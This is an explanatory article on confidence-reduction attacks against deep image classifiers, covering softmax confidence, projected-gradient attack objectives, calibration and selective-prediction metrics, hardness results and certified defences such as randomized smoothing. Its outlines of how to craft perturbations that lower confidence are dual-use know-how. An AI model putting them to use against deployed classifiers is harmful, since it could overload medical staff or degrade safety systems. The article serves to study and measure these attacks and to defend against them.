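# Low-confidence inputs and confidence-reduction attacks on deep image classifiers

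## What classifier confidence is, and what it means to lower it

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the image's pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic. The settings of that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on images that people have labelled. Along with the label, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence, and many systems act on both. For example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently determine whether something is in the road, and that a doctor should take over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

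An attacker can exploit arrangements like these by lowering the classifier's confidence. This can make the car discount its camera, or send the doctor many scans that needed no second look, even though the labels may all stay correct. A confidence-reduction attack is a deliberate change to an input that lowers the classifier's confidence in this way. One can also build an image from scratch so that the classifier gives it low confidence. Both methods depend on how the classifier computes its confidence.

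### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. The score is called a logit and can be any real number. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, z₂ and so on into K probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes every term positive, then divides by the sum so that the terms add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. True-label confidence is the probability of the correct class, whether or not the classifier predicts it, so it equals the confidence exactly when the classifier is right.

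Predictive entropy takes in the whole list of probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy of the predicted probabilities is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum, ln K nats, when all K classes are equally probable. The decision boundary is the set of images for which the two highest probabilities are equal, so a small change to such an image can decide which of the two classes is predicted.

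Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits is given an image of a 7, and its logits are 5 for the 7, 2 for the 1, and 0 for each of the other eight digits. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and eight ones, which add up to 163.8, so the confidence is 148.4 / 163.8, or 0.906. The entropy is 0.48 nats, against a maximum of 2.30. If the logit for the 7 drops to 2.1 and the others stay the same, the label is still 7, but its probability falls to 0.347. The 1 is now at 0.314 and the other eight digits are at 0.042 each, and the entropy rises to 1.80 nats. The table adds three more cases, with the eight remaining logits at zero in every row.

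| Logit for 7 (correct) | Logit for 1 | Predicted label | Confidence | True-label confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.48 |
| 2.1 | 2 | 7 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.408 | 0.150 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.045 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 2.30 |

### Three aims that look alike

An attacker can lower a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted label, as in the drop from 0.906 to 0.347. Such an attack is called label-preserving. It does not change the classifier's accuracy, so anyone who checks only the labels will miss it.

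Lowering the true-label confidence until the label changes can raise the confidence the classifier reports. When the logit for the 7 falls from 2.1 to 1, the probability of the 7 drops to 0.150 and the classifier labels the image a 1. The reported confidence is now the probability of the 1, and it rises from 0.347 to 0.408. An attacker who keeps going can reach the fourth row, where the classifier gives the wrong label with the same 0.906 confidence it once gave the right one. A system that screens out low-confidence answers would accept this image, although its true-label confidence is the lowest in the table. So a claim that an attack "reduces confidence" can mean nearly opposite things, depending on whether the writer means the probability of the true label or that of the predicted label.

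Flattening the whole output means driving all ten probabilities towards 0.1, and the last row comes very close. In that row, 7 is still the top class by a tenth of a logit, but a flattening attack would be just as successful if 7 had lost by the same margin, because its success doesn't depend on which label ranks first.

The table also shows that higher confidence does not always mean lower entropy. The third row has higher confidence than the second but also higher entropy, because entropy depends on how the remaining probability is spread and confidence does not. This cannot happen with only two classes, where a tie means 0.5 each, which is both the lowest possible confidence and the highest possible entropy. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, base part of their theory on this two-class fact, and reason more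 generally that entropy rises as an image nears the boundary. With ten classes, a tie for first place guarantees only that the confidence is at most 0.5, and the entropy there can be anywhere from 0.69 to 2.30 nats. In the example, the tie occurs when both logits are 2, where the entropy is 1.83, and the entropy keeps rising for a while after the label changes.

### How an attacker changes the output

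An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to alter the classifier's output. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. It often caps the change to each pixel value. Ledda and colleagues allow 8/255 of the full brightness range on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A full-access ("white-box") attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise or lower a chosen output. A query-only ("black-box") attacker sees only the outputs for the images he submits, and has to work by trial and error or train a substitute model to attack. The standard full-access method is projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient, moves every pixel a small step in the useful direction,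 brings any pixel that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeats. Ledda and colleagues use 150 repetitions in their experiments. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) describes nearly the same loop under the name "basic iterative method".

The same loop can serve any of the three aims by changing a different quantity. To lower confidence and keep the label, it lowers the probability of the predicted class on condition that no other class overtakes it, a formulation that Ledda and colleagues credit to Galil and El-Yaniv. To change the label, it lowers the true-label confidence without that condition. To flatten the output, Ledda and colleagues have it minimise −(1/K) Σₖ ln pₖ, the cross-entropy between the output and a uniform target. In the example, this quantity is 4.40 for the original image and 2.75 once the logit for the 7 is down to 2.1, and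 its minimum is 2.30. This last objective does not require the label to stay the same, so an attack that uses it may or may not change the label.

### What the confidence is for

The harm from lowering a classifier's confidence depends on how the confidence score is used. In selective prediction, the classifier answers only when its confidence clears a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and the case usually goes to a person, to a slower model or back for more data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis by Rabanser (2025), describes such a system by its coverage, the share of inputs that get an answer, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 images and gets 24 of those wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3%. If an attacker then pushes the confidence of 200 correct answers below the threshold without changing any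 predicted label, coverage falls to 60% and selective risk rises to 4%, because the same 24 errors are now among 600 answers.

The threshold is set by weighing the penalty for a wrong answer against the penalty for abstaining, which Rabanser traces to a rule that Chow published in 1957. Let a wrong answer carry a penalty of 1 and an abstention a smaller penalty c. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so answering is at least as good as abstaining when p is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 0.9. The 7 in the example is just above this threshold at 0.906 and far below it at 0.347.

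This sum works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that p matches the chance of being right. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a well-calibrated model that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, should get about 80 right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that a small, older five-layer network was close to well calibrated on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class set of small photographs, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. This pattern has since changed somewhat. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites later work by Minderer and co-workers, who found that vision transformers, a newer design, were better calibrated than earlier convolutional networks.

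Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so a single confidence of 0.347 can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If an attacker takes 100 images that the classifier labels correctly and lowers its confidence on each to about 0.35 without changing the label, accuracy on those images is 100% but average confidence is about 35%. The classifier is now badly underconfident on them, however well calibrated it was on clean images.

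Confidence can also be low without an attack. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend for correcting overconfidence, divides all the logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. In the example, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence for the original 7 from 0.906 to 0.532. The image is unchanged, and the label cannot change because dividing by a positive constant keeps the logits in the same order. No single confidence level therefore counts as low for every model, so a loss of confidence has to be measured against a baseline, normally the same model's output on the unaltered image.

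### Two reasons to be uncertain

Low confidence is sometimes appropriate. Ledda and colleagues distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. For example, a hastily written character may be a 5 or an S, and more training cannot settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about mushrooms cannot tell by looking whether one is poisonous, but could learn to. An out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, raises epistemic uncertainty.

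The usual ways of measuring calibration don't suit ambiguous images well. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* points out that the established methods all assume one correct label per image. A stroke that half of all readers take for a 5 and half for an S has no single correct label, and an output of 0.5 for each would describe it accurately.

One list of softmax probabilities is not enough to identify the source of the uncertainty. By convention, researchers treat its entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they compare several models, or several plausible settings of one model's weights, and measure how much the predictions differ. Suppose two models classify the same image. If each gives 0.5 to the 5 and 0.5 to the S, both predictions indicate that the image is ambiguous. If one gives 0.99 to the 5 and the other gives 0.99 to the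 S, the average is still 0.5 each, with the same entropy, but the disagreement points to missing knowledge. A confidence-reduction attack can produce the same probabilities. The altered 7 may be neither ambiguous to a reader nor unlike the images the model was trained on, but the model's output will look as if it were one or the other. According to Ledda and colleagues, nearly all published attacks on uncertainty target estimates from a single fixed network; the exception they name is their own earlier work.

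### Where the goal got its name

The term goes back at least to Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, who drew up a chart of possible attackers. Along one side they ranked what the attacker knows, from the full training data and network down to a handful of recorded inputs and outputs. Along the other they ranked what he wants, in four steps of rising difficulty, with confidence reduction as the mildest. Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the same four with a stop sign:

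- confidence reduction: the classifier still labels the sign correctly, with a lower probability;
- misclassification: the label becomes anything other than a stop sign;
- targeted misclassification: any input at all comes out as a "go" sign;
- source/target misclassification: this particular stop sign comes out as a "go" sign.

Other surveys adopted the scheme. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) states that a confidence-reduction attack need not change the prediction, and likewise ranks it among the easiest attacks.

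The ranking is sound for a modest loss of confidence. As a perturbation that changes the label is increased gradually from zero to full strength, the original class must at some point tie with another, and its probability there is at most 0.5. Any budget large enough to change the label is therefore large enough to lower confidence to that level. This argument does not cover the last row of the table, because a confidence of 0.109 requires all ten classes to have nearly equal probabilities, and a path from 7 to 1 need not pass near such a point. Flattening an output may well be harder than changing a label, and the four-step scheme does not account for it.

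For some years after 2015, confidence reduction was listed as an attack goal but little studied. Papernot and colleagues built their own algorithm for source/target misclassification, and it succeeds only when the label reaches the target. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) kept confidence reduction on its list of goals but remarked that "it is not explored in the adversarial example literature". It suggested a use in active learning, where people label the images that the model is least sure about. The same researchers' later survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), listed only targeted and untargeted misclassification. The definition of an adversarial example probably contributed to this neglect. Both surveys define it as an input that gets a wrong label, so a perturbation that keeps the label correct does not count, however much it lowers confidence.

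Interest in lowering confidence came from researchers studying abstention and uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues name Galil and El-Yaniv as the first to attack the uncertainty measure itself, in a classifier that could reject inputs. Papernot and colleagues had classed confidence reduction as a threat to the integrity of the output, meaning its correctness, but Ledda and colleagues treat a deliberate rise in uncertainty as a threat to availability. Their example is a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to judge whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty on every record could overload the staff with unnecessary tests, without knowing any correct diagnosis.

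## How a loss of confidence is measured

Suppose a classifier labels ten images. It gets eight right, each with a confidence of 0.95, and two wrong, each at 0.65. A system that accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 takes the eight correct ones and sends the other two to a person. Two attacks separately alter the ten images without changing any predicted label. Attack A lowers every confidence by 0.35, to 0.60 for the correct answers and 0.30 for the wrong ones. Attack B lowers the confidence of the correct answers to 0.55 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.65.

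The simplest measure is the change in mean confidence, which falls from 0.89 to 0.54 under attack A and to 0.57 under attack B. Attack A looks slightly worse by this measure, but the mean does not show which answers lost confidence. Correct answers still have higher confidence than wrong ones after attack A, but lower confidence than wrong ones after attack B.

A fall in mean confidence is also hard to interpret without the accuracy after the attack. *BOSS* (2021) presents a method for building images that produce a requested output and compares it with an older attack, NewtonFool, on handwritten digits. Both reduced mean true-label confidence from 99% to about 67%. Accuracy stayed at 98.1% with the new method but fell to 75.5% with NewtonFool, so NewtonFool had changed the predicted label on more than a fifth of the images. Unchanged accuracy does not prove that an attack preserved the labels,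 since one wrong label may have replaced another. The strict check is to compare each image's predicted label before and after the attack.

### Calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the N answers:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

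If each confidence value in the example has its own bin, the ECE before the attack is 0.8 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.65| = 0.17. Attack A raises it to 0.38 and attack B to 0.49.

Because of the absolute value, ECE alone doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence. A classifier that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of 0.17 whether it reports a confidence of 0.63 on every answer or 0.97 on every answer. A rise in ECE after an attack therefore doesn't show that confidence fell.

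Ledda and colleagues drop the absolute value to get a signed ECE, in which positive values mean underconfidence. Their printed formula uses confidence minus accuracy, which would give the opposite sign, but their tables follow the stated convention. Using accuracy minus confidence, the signed ECE in the example is −0.09 before the attack, +0.26 after attack A and +0.23 after attack B.

Keeping the sign lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. With the mean confidence in each bin, the signed ECE equals the overall accuracy minus the overall mean confidence. (Ledda and colleagues use the midpoint of each bin, which gives slightly different numbers.) An attacker who moved the eight correct answers to 0.75 and the two wrong ones to 1 would produce a signed ECE of zero but an ordinary ECE of 0.40, so it is safer to report both.

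Errors can also cancel within the bins of the ordinary ECE. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) warn in *Calibration Attacks* that ECE depends on the number of bins and can come out too low when underconfident and overconfident answers share a bin. For example, if Attack B is scored with only two bins, split at 0.5, all ten answers fall in the upper bin, where accuracy is 0.8 and mean confidence is 0.57. The ECE is then 0.23 instead of 0.49.

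For this reason they also report the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) calibration error, which needs no bins. One sorts the answers from lowest to highest confidence, keeps a running total of correctness minus confidence, and takes the largest size that the total reaches:

KS = maxᵢ |Σⱼ₌₁…ᵢ (cⱼ − pⱼ)| / N

Here cⱼ is 1 if answer j is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and pⱼ is its confidence. After attack B, the eight correct answers come first and add 0.45 each, which raises the total to 3.6. The two wrong answers then lower it to 2.3. Dividing the peak of 3.6 by the ten answers gives a KS error of 0.36. The KS error has no sign either, and opposite errors can still offset each other in the running total, so it is lower here than the ECE of 0.49.

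### Thresholds and ranking

The operator of a system with a fixed threshold cares about coverage and selective risk. At the threshold of 0.7, coverage was 80% before the attack, with no errors, and both attacks reduce coverage to zero. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a small study of when to accept a classifier's answers, notes that selective risk is undefined when the system accepts nothing, and never reports it as zero. This matters under attack because a reported error rate of 0% would make a system that has stopped working look perfect.

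After attack A, the operator can lower the threshold to 0.5, and the system again accepts the eight correct answers and rejects the two wrong ones. After attack B, no threshold accepts the correct answers without also accepting the wrong ones. A threshold of 0.6 accepts only the two errors, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts everything.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) measures this loss of order without choosing a threshold. One accepts the answers one at a time, starting with the most confident, notes the error rate Rₖ among the first k, and averages over all N steps:

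AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

A lower AURC is better. Before the attack, the error rate is zero for the first eight answers, then 1/9, then 2/10, which gives an AURC of 0.031, the lowest possible with eight correct answers and two wrong ones. Attack A doesn't change the order, so the AURC stays the same. Attack B puts the two errors first, which raises the AURC to 0.486. If several answers have the same confidence, Gogulapati uses the error rate expected from a random order. Ten tied answers would therefore give an AURC of 0.2, so the confidence after attack B ranks the answers worse than a random order would on average.

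| Measure | Before | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Signed ECE | −0.09 | +0.26 | +0.23 |
| KS error | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Coverage at threshold 0.7 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.7 | 0% | undefined | undefined |
| Coverage at threshold 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Selective risk at threshold 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
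| AURC | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.486 |

Worse calibration, lower coverage at a fixed threshold and worse ranking are thus different kinds of damage, and a good score on one is no evidence about the others. If an attacker moved all ten confidences to 0.80, the ECE would be zero because accuracy is also 80%. That is better than before the attack, but the confidences would no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. AURC does not detect the loss of coverage. It is the same before and after attack A, although the system with the 0.7 threshold has stopped answering.

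Rabanser makes the related point that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Suppose the operator corrects each confidence with a rule that never reverses the order of two values. Such a rule can undo attack A but not attack B, because after attack B the wrong answers would still rank at least as high as the correct ones.

Undoing attack A also requires that the attacker treated every image alike. If he lowers the confidence of only four of the eight correct answers to 0.60 and leaves the other six images untouched, the ECE is 0.31, lower than under attack A. But the ranking is worse, because those four correct answers now fall below the two errors at 0.65, and the AURC rises to 0.149.

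### The largest calibration error an attacker can cause

A label-preserving attacker cannot push the ECE all the way to 1. Let q be the classifier's accuracy and K the number of classes. The confidence is the largest of K probabilities that add up to 1, so it is at least 1/K. A correct answer can therefore contribute a gap of at most 1 − 1/K. A wrong answer contributes the most at a confidence of 1, where its gap is 1. Putting answers together in a bin can cancel gaps but cannot enlarge them, so:

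ECE ≤ q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

Obadinma and colleagues derive this limit for what they call the maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in correct answers towards 1/K and raises confidence in wrong answers towards 1. The attacker has to know which answers are wrong. In practice, confidence in each correct answer must also stay slightly above 1/K, or its label would no longer be the single most probable class.

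One of their classifiers has an accuracy of 0.881 on 100 classes, which gives a limit of 1 − 0.881/100, or 0.991. With 100 classes, the limit lies between 0.99 and 1 whatever the classifier's accuracy, and it does not depend on the perturbation budget. This upper bound therefore does not predict what an attack will achieve.

Their own attack reached an ECE of only 0.61 on this classifier, which they attribute to the limited number of iterations. The stopping rule is probably another reason. To lower confidence, the attack narrows the gap between the two highest probabilities and stops once it is below 0.01. Two classes at 0.5 each satisfy this rule, although 0.5 is far above 1/100. If every correct answer ended in such a tie and every wrong answer reached 1, the ECE would be 1 − q/2, or 0.56.

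### Measures that use the whole output

All the measures so far use only the probability of one class. An attacker who wants a particular spread of probabilities needs to compare the whole output P with the requested one Q. *BOSS* uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence for this:

JS(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the requested probabilities P and the classifier's output Q is H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2, where H is the entropy and M is the average of P and Q. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Suppose the attacker requests a probability of 0.6 for the correct digit and an equal share of the remaining 0.4 for each of the other nine. If the classifier instead gives all of the 0.4 to a single wrong digit, the label and confidence match the request, but the divergence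 is 0.30.

This number measures how closely the attacker matched the target distribution, so its meaning depends on the choice of target. An attack designed for a different goal can score badly and still do a lot of harm. NewtonFool, for instance, only lowers the probability of the original class, so its poor divergence in the *BOSS* comparison partly reflects a task it was not designed for.

Ledda and colleagues take a different approach and ask how far an attacker can move the entropy in either direction. For one image, the uncertainty span is the highest entropy that an attack reaches within the budget minus the lowest. The mean uncertainty span is the average over the data set:

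MUS = mean of [H(x + δ↑) − H(x + δ↓)]

Here H(x + δ) is the entropy of the output for the altered image, δ↑ is the change that raises the entropy most, and δ↓ is the change that lowers it most. They also report the mean of the squared spans, which gives extra weight to images whose entropy an attacker can change most.

The span can be measured without correct labels, so an attacker who has none can still use it, but a wide span may come mostly from lowering the entropy. Isolating a loss of confidence requires comparing the upper end with the entropy of the unaltered image. A narrow span doesn't always indicate a good classifier, since one that gave every class the same probability on every image would have a span of zero and be useless. A measured span can also be too small, because a real attack may miss the true extremes. Ledda and colleagues mark one model's very low figure as unreliable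 because its design can defeat attacks that follow gradients.

Entropy figures from data sets with different numbers of classes also need rescaling before they are compared. The maximum entropy for K classes is ln K, which is 2.30 nats for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, so a span of 0.5 nats covers 22% of the possible range with ten classes and 7% with a thousand. Dividing by ln K puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, and this can reverse a comparison. The widest mean span that Ledda and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, 0.92 nats, is smaller than the narrowest they found on ImageNet, 1.35 nats. After division, the CIFAR-10 span is larger, at 0.40 against 0.20. The comparison is still rough, because the attacker's budget on CIFAR-10 was twice as large.

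### The size and cost of the change

A loss of confidence is only remarkable if the image has changed little. Two norms are common measures of the change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes differently. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), each between 0 and 1. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives 1 for both norms.

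Neither norm depends on how the changes are arranged, though the arrangement affects what a person sees. The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of it. It compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. For patches x and y:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

The μ terms are mean brightness values, σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances, σₓᵧ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. Identical images score 1. For a mid-grey patch whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.05, brightening every pixel by 8/255 leaves the SSIM at about 0.998. Randomly brightening or darkening each pixel by the same amount lowers it to about 0.86, even though the two changes have the same norms.

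*BOSS* uses SSIM rather than a newer measure that matches human perception more closely, because the newer measure itself relies on a classifier. But SSIM only compares pixels, so a small stroke that makes a 5 look halfway to an S may barely change the score, even though the classifier's lower confidence would then be correct.

Researchers measure the effort a query-only attack takes by counting its queries. They usually give both the mean and the median, because a few images that need many queries can dominate the mean. In one test by Obadinma and colleagues, the mean was 76 queries and the median was 1. The count also depends on when the attack stops. Theirs stops when it reaches its goal or after 1,000 iterations, so a stricter goal would raise the count and a lower iteration limit would cap it. Query counts are comparable only between attacks that cause the same loss of confidence under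 the same limit.

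## What theory says about how far confidence can be lowered

An attacker who wants low confidence can aim for a tie between the two leading classes or for equal probabilities across all K classes. A two-way tie requires only that the two highest logits be equal, which is one equation, while equal probabilities require all K logits to be equal, which is K − 1 equations. In general, a tie for first place among m classes takes m − 1 equations and guarantees a confidence of at most 1/m, which is 0.5 for a two-way tie and 1/K for equal probabilities.

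A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can vary and only nine equations to satisfy, but a solution need not lie close to any particular photograph.

### The distance to a tie and to a uniform output

The handwritten 7 from the earlier example has logits of 5 for the 7, 2 for the 1 and 0 for each of the other eight digits. Suppose that near this image each logit changes in proportion to the change in the pixels, that the attacker can change each logit independently, and that changing one logit by 1 requires a pixel change with an L2 norm of 1.

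The smallest change that produces a tie lowers the logit for the 7 by 1.5 and raises the logit for the 1 by 1.5, so that both are 3.5. This change has size √(1.5² + 1.5²), or 2.12, and reduces the confidence to 0.45. The smallest change that makes the output uniform moves all ten logits to their mean of 0.7. Its size is √(4.3² + 1.3² + 8 × 0.7²), or 4.91, and it reduces the confidence to 0.10. An attacker limited to a change of size 3 can reach the tie but not the uniform output.

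Real logits do not move so independently. If the strokes that make a digit look more like a 1 also make it look more like a 4, the attacker may need a much larger change to equalise all ten logits, or may be unable to do so within the budget. However, the distance to a tie between the 7 and the 1 depends only on the difference between their two logits.

The choice of target matters for the same reason. The target for boundary images in *BOSS* is 0.5 for each of two classes and zero for the rest. This is stricter than only requiring the two classes to tie, because it fixes all K probabilities. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the attacker can only approach this target.

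### Why a prescribed output can be hard to find

*BOSS* proves that finding an image that is close to a reference image and for which the classifier gives a prescribed output is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

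The proof starts from the clique problem, which is already known to be NP-complete. Given some points, with lines joining some of them, the task is to find k points that are all joined to one another. The proof turns this into an image problem as follows:

- The image has one pixel per point, with a value from 0 to 1, and the reference image is all zeros.
- The network has one hidden unit for each point and one for each line. With t as a small constant, a point's unit outputs t if its pixel is at 1 and nothing if the pixel is at or below 1 − t. A line's unit outputs t only if the pixels at both ends are at 1.
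- The first logit is the sum of the point units, and the second is the sum of the line units.
- The distance limit lets at most k pixels rise above 1 − t.
- The required output is the one that a clique of k points would produce, with no tolerance for error.

For k = 4 and t = 0.1, a clique has four points and six lines, so the logits are 0.4 and 0.6 and the output is 0.450 and 0.550. If one line is missing, the second logit drops to 0.5 and the output is 0.475 and 0.525. An image with the required output exists exactly when the graph contains a clique of four, so a fast method for finding the image would also find the clique. The proof assumes that k is greater than 3, because a clique of three has three lines and gives the same tied output as the blank reference image.

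The published proof has a gap because it treats the required softmax output as fixing each logit, when that output fixes only the difference between them. The theorem still holds because, with at most k pixels above 1 − t, the second logit exceeds the first by the required amount only if those pixels form a complete clique and are all at 1.

### Why gradient methods still work

The theorem does not show that lowering confidence is hard. The blank reference image in the proof already has an output of 0.5 for each class, the lowest confidence possible with two classes. The hard task in the example is raising the confidence to exactly 0.550. An output of 0.525 counts as a failure, although it would suffice for an attacker who only wanted a low-confidence output.

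The proof also depends on a network built to encode a graph, and there is no reason to expect training on photographs to produce one. Assuming NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most believe, NP-completeness rules out only a fast method that works for every network and every image. An attacker can follow the gradient, accept an approximate result, and move on to another image if the search gets stuck. *BOSS* uses gradients to find approximate solutions. Obadinma and colleagues lowered the confidence of one CIFAR-100 classifier without gradients, using a query-only attack that took an average of 74 queries per image.

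Defending a classifier is harder than attacking it, because the defender must rule out every harmful image within the budget and the attacker needs only one. According to *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on guarantees for medical image classifiers, computing a network's exact robustness is coNP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as proving that a graph has no clique of a given size. Testing with attacks can't rule out every harmful image, since a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Defenders can instead try to train a network that resists attacks, or calculate a conservative upper bound on the damage.

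### Adversarial training with two classes

Adversarial training means training on images perturbed to raise the network's loss. Ledda and colleagues work out what it does to confidence when there are only two classes, A and B. Let z be the probability that an image's correct label is A, and let a be the probability that the network gives to A. Ordinary training minimises this loss:

−z ln a − (1 − z) ln(1 − a)

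The minimum is at a = z, so the ideal network is perfectly calibrated. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by an amount b, the attack strength. This b is a change in the output, not in the pixels. The loss becomes:

−z ln(a − b) − (1 − z) ln(1 − a − b)

Setting the derivative to zero gives a new optimum:

a = z − b(2z − 1)

For z = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the network's output for A is 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.74. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57 nats, although the image is unaltered. A system with a threshold of 0.8 would accept the answer from an ordinary network and reject the one from the adversarially trained network. The formula always multiplies the output's distance from 0.5 by 1 − 2b.

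The analysis assumes unlimited data, so that no uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and a network flexible enough to reach the best output for each image separately. It also assumes the perturbation does not change the true probability of each label. Ledda and colleagues use one value of b for both classes and treat it as constant while solving for a, although training changes how far an attack can move the output.

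The theorem covers any b of zero or more, but its logarithms are defined only when b is below one half, because a and 1 − a must both exceed b and they add up to 1. At b = 1, the formula would turn an output of 0.9 into 0.1 and reverse the label.

Ledda and colleagues infer that adversarial training also leaves less room for raising entropy. With two classes, an attack that changes the label must cross the decision boundary, where entropy reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats. They reason that if an attack can push fewer images across the boundary, the upper end of the uncertainty span must fall.

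A defence that prevents label changes may do little to prevent loss of confidence. In the example, the attack lowers the output for A from 0.74 to 0.54. The label is still A, so a test that counts label changes would record a success for the defence. But the entropy is 0.690 nats, more than 99% of the maximum. An image can end up right beside the decision boundary without crossing it, and counting label changes does not show how often this happens.

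Adversarial training also lowers confidence on unaltered images, in this example by 0.16, from 0.9 to 0.74. If it cuts the attack strength from 0.36 to 0.2, the attacked confidence is 0.54, the same as for an ordinary network. The defence protects confidence only if it cuts the attack strength below 0.2. Ledda and colleagues' formula does not predict how large the reduction will be, so this has to be measured on real networks.

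### Guaranteed confidence by randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a lower limit on confidence that holds against any attack within a given distance. The method makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. In its usual form, the predicted label for each copy counts as one vote. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the votes stay the same.

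Counting votes discards confidence, since a noisy copy classified with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports very little correlation between the classifier's confidence and the distance over which the label was guaranteed. The paper's method uses the average of the softmax probabilities over the noisy copies as the smoothed classifier's output.

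Let p be the average probability of the predicted class, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and R the largest L2 change the attacker may make. Their simpler theorem guarantees that this average stays at or above:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If p is 0.9 and R equals σ, the guaranteed value is 0.61. If R is twice σ, it drops to 0.24. The guaranteed value is so low because it must hold even for the worst classifier with that average, which gives full confidence on one side of a flat boundary and none on the other.

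Kumar and colleagues get a stronger limit by accounting for how the confidence varies among the noisy copies. Suppose every copy, over the whole range of the noise, gives the predicted class a probability of 0.55. The average then stays at 0.55 however far the attacker shifts the cloud. The simpler theorem uses only the average, so it guarantees just 0.19 when R equals σ.

To use the variation, their second theorem takes a series of levels s₁, s₂ and so on, and the share pⱼ of copies whose score is at least sⱼ. With s₀ = 0, the guaranteed average is:

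Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − R/σ)

For example, if half the copies score 0.8 and half score almost 1, the average is 0.9. When R equals σ, the new limit is 0.8 + 0.2 × Φ(−1), or 0.83, while the simpler theorem gives 0.61.

The classifier can only run on a finite number of noisy copies, which weakens the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. This leaves a margin of about 0.006 on each pⱼ, which lowers the limit in the example from 0.83 to 0.78. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the second theorem still guaranteed a given confidence for noticeably more images than the simpler one.

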